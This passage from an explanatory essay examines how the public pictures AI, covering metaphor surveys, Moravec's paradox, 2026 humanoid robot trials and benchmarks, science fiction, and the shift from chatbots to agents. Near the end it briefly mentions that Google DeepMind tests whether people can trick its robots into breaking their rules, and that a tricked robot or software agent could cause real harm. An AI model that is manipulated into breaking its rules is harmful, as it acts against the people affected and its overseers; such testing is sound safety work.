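Pew's 8 per cent without an answer is similarly hard to compare with the third or so of British respondents who had heard of AI but did not describe it, because giving one word is easier than giving a definition. Pew's figure also includes people who skipped the question online and people who told a telephone interviewer that they didn't know, so it combines people who had no expectations with people who were too impatient to answer.

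Newspapers and picture libraries need images to represent AI. Better Images of AI, a project that began in 2021, gives away pictures meant to replace the white robots and glowing blue brains that often illustrate articles on the subject. ChatGPT has not made AI much easier to illustrate, because a photograph of someone using it only shows a person typing. People who use a chatbot may still see a silver humanoid above an article about it.

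### Tools, brains and friends

*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) asked 12,933 Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works. Participants completed the sentence "AI is like … because …" and were told that accuracy did not matter much. They were recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. About a thousand people responded each month from May 2023 to August 2024, except for four months when technical problems prevented data collection.

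After removing unusable answers, including 276 that looked too much like ChatGPT's own, the researchers had 11,790 metaphors. A language model turned each one into a list of numbers, so that metaphors with similar meanings had similar lists, and another program used the lists to sort the metaphors into about 50 groups. The researchers then merged these by hand into 20. "A chef combining ingredients", for example, went into the same group as stringing ideas together.

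The most common metaphors were a tool, such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife, and a brain, at about 10 per cent each. Then came a search engine (9 per cent), an assistant (8), a robot (8) and a computer (7). About 4 per cent of people compared AI to a genie, a wizard or a fortune-teller. Bostrom had also used the genie, but many people seem to have thought of it without having heard of him. One participant described AI as Google pretending to be a human, an idea close to the pupils' drawings of experts working inside the search engine.

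Cheng and colleagues also wanted to know whether people were describing something like a person. They used a language model to estimate how naturally "he", "she" or "it" would fit in place of "AI" in each metaphor, and calculated

*A* = log [(*P*(he) + *P*(she)) ÷ *P*(it)].

If *A* is above zero, the human pronouns fit better and the metaphor counts as humanlike. For "AI is a teacher", suppose the model gives invented probabilities of 0.3 for "he", 0.2 for "she" and 0.1 for "it". The ratio is 5 and its logarithm is positive, so the metaphor counts as humanlike. "AI is a calculator" would not count, because hardly anyone writes "she is a calculator".

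The share of humanlike metaphors rose by 34 per cent over the period. A similar measure of warmth rose by 41 per cent, while one of competence fell by 8 per cent. Comparisons to teachers, friends, assistants and children became more common, and comparisons to computers and search engines became less common. The paper reports a rise in mirror metaphors in one place and a fall in another. Robot metaphors also became more common, so the chatbot did not simply replace the robot in people's minds, at least in the first two years. Some participants clearly called ChatGPT a robot without imagining that it had a physical body, but others wrote about the Terminator.

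Most of the metaphors that gained ground are people in particular jobs or relationships, and none of these roles needs a body. This fits the Royal Society's suggestion that humans are the model for intelligent beings, with conversation now making machines seem human as a metal face did before. However, the study began six months after ChatGPT came out, so it has no figures from before the release. Data collection stopped just before OpenAI demonstrated its new voice and resumed for only one month afterwards. The change in metaphors was therefore under way without the voice, and nobody can tell from these data what the voice added.

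### Why fluent speech came before capable hands

Film robots such as C-3PO could walk, talk and pick things up from the start because they were played by actors in costumes. Engineers have to build each of these abilities separately.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, observed in his book *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could already play draughts well and match adults on some intelligence tests, but nobody could give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He explained it by evolution: animals have been seeing, balancing and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made these skills so good that people don't notice how hard they are. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people find it difficult because they are not very well adapted to it. How hard a person finds a task is therefore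 a poor guide to how hard it will be for a machine.

Language doesn't fit Moravec's reasoning neatly. Small children learn to talk without lessons, so conversation ought to have been among the harder things for machines, and for most of the history of computing it was. Siri, for example, struggled for a decade with follow-up questions like "What about tomorrow?" The supply of examples better explains the order in which abilities arrived after 2020. People had been writing for centuries and had put a great deal of that writing on the internet, and a program that has to produce text can learn from text directly. There was no similar store of what hands do. A video of a woman opening a jar shows her fingers but not how hard they press, or what she felt just before the lid moved. Mistakes also do more damage in the physical world, where a robot's clumsy grip can break a glass, while a chatbot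 can carry on after a clumsy word.

Moravec's point about effort still explains much of what people get wrong about robots. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) reports that a robot at that year's World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing ran 100 metres faster than any human ever has. The best robot a year earlier had needed more than 20 seconds. Chinese humanoids had also performed backflips on television. But Karol Hausman, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, said that picking up a can of Coke was very difficult for a robot, and that people, himself included, were bad at judging which feats were impressive. Displays can also mislead when people control the robots remotely, as they apparently did with the Tesla humanoids that served drinks at a party in October 2024.

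### Humanoids at the end of 2026

Humanoid robots have started to do some factory work. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) describes a trial that Google DeepMind announced on 10 November 2026. Apollo 2, a humanoid made by the American company Apptronik, worked on running production lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. It took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each car needed, succeeding 96 per cent of the time. Its control program, Gemini Robotics 2.5, turns camera images and instructions in words into movements.

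This is a real but narrow job, and grasping with humanlike hands has been a weak point. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives results for the previous model. With five-fingered hands, the robot unscrewed a light bulb in 92 per cent of attempts, but installed one in only 36 per cent and tied a rubbish bag in 44 per cent. A pair of arms with simple two-fingered grippers did better on most of its own tasks, so the human shape was not obviously an advantage. Most industrial robots now in use don't perceive or decide much. They follow a script or a person controls them, according to the research group Epoch AI.

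General language models can now control robots as well. In 2022, Google used one to divide a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps, starting with fetching a rag, while other software moved the robot. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, could specify a robot arm's movements itself. With an arm and some brushes, it painted a recognisable Golden Gate Bridge. A doctoral student at Yale said the model had "kind of shocked people" in robotics, though it was not yet very useful, because it needed several seconds of processing before each movement.

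In November, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, tested nine language models by having each write code to control a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints. A separate program kept the robot from falling over. For each of ten household and industrial tasks, a model had five practice attempts, kept the notes and code it had written, and then tried the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts in the new scenes.

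The average hides a familiar gap between tasks. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine models could steer the robot through a warehouse, and that Astra played a toy piano perfectly. But none of them got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in total. When they did lift a box onto a shelf, they squeezed it between the robot's palms without closing its fingers. Results were also uneven in a 42-task test in Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, where GPT-6 Astra did very well at arranging numbered tiles into the largest possible number and badly at fitting tubes into a rack.

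Complete jobs are harder still. In Robots' Last Exam, a test with simulated cafés, shops and laboratories, nine models attempted 16 whole jobs, such as preparing a drink from start to finish. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports that the best model finished five when it could use free-floating grippers, but no model finished any when it had to use a robot's body. The best model completed 46 of 80 short tasks, or 57.5 per cent. If it had that chance of success at every step and the steps were independent, it would finish a five-step job about 6 per cent of the time (0.575⁵) and a ten-step job about 0.4 per cent of the time. Real steps are not independent, but the calculation gives an idea of why a model that often completes short tasks can still fail at whole jobs.

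At the end of 2026, a program that can prove theorems is slowly learning to do physical tasks, such as carrying tea, by writing code. Tests of this ability may go out of date quickly, because the models improved so much during the year. If humanoids are common in homes by 2040, the people who drew AI as a silver humanoid will have been right about one form it takes, but wrong to expect that form first.

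### Was fiction wrong, or did people ignore it?

Critics such as Kelly and Underwood have partly blamed science fiction for the public's poor picture of AI. On this view, people expected AI to have a body or be a giant computer because writers had portrayed it that way.

Altman's phrase "AI from the movies" suggests that people already had a picture of AI they could talk to. The *Star Trek* computer, HAL and Samantha all answered when people spoke to them, and in 1946 Leinster had imagined a question-answering machine in every home. People such as Carlsmith dismissed this picture because it came from science fiction.

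The match with *Her* is weaker support for this second view than it looks. Fiction contains hundreds of machines, so almost any AI product would resemble one of them, and Altman chose his example after he had built the product. If OpenAI had released a robot butler, he could have posted "C-3PO", and people would have said that fiction had been right about that. A fairer test would be which stories people had in mind beforehand, and the evidence on that is less favourable. In the British survey, far more people had come across the idea that computers would become more powerful than us than had come across the idea of AI as a perfect friend.

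Neither account easily explains the surprise at OpenAI. Its developers could already picture a talking machine, and they took language models more seriously than almost anyone. They had low expectations because earlier chatbots had been disappointing, not because of films.

The second view is closer to the truth about conversation itself, because many people had seen a machine hold a conversation on screen and could have asked what it would be like to own one. But the critics have the better case about how conversational machines arrived. No famous film, not even *Her*, showed half the adults in a country typing questions to the same program, or an office worker using it to write a report.

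### The chatbot as a new stock picture

By 2030, picturing AI as a chatbot may mislead people as much as picturing it as a robot did in 2015. A chatbot answers a message and then waits for the next one. An agent is usually a language model too, but it works in a loop. Someone gives it a goal, and it chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a command, reads the result and chooses the next action. It can continue without supervision until it judges that the job is done. One of Artificial Analysis's tests uses office projects that would last several weeks, with many linked tasks and thousands of files. In another, on tasks from 44 occupations, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 took about 60 turns per task.

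A man who pictures AI as a chatbot will think about what it might tell him, and may worry about getting bad advice on his lease. He is less likely to wonder what happens if a program with access to his email spends the night negotiating with his landlord's program. Infobae draws a similar contrast in explaining why Google DeepMind tests whether people can trick its robots into breaking their rules. A tricked chatbot gives an improper answer, but a tricked robot does something in the physical world. A software agent with a password can also do harm, even though it has no body.

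The only figures that bear directly on this are Pew's, in which fewer than one person in 200 thought first of agents. We would expect that if chatbots kept people from noticing agents, but there are more ordinary explanations. Agents were newer than chatbots in February 2026, and many people start one by typing into ChatGPT, so some who answered "ChatGPT" may have meant an agent. Pew also asked only for the first thing that came to mind, so respondents might have named agents second, or described them well if asked what AI does when nobody is typing to it.

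In the experiments on examples, people tended to change the details of whatever they started from and keep its basic layout. Someone who starts from ChatGPT may likewise imagine a cleverer or kinder chatbot and keep the turn-taking, which agents do without. But ChatGPT has one advantage over the Terminator as a starting point, because it is a real machine that people use every week. When the company behind it adds an agent, they can try it for themselves.
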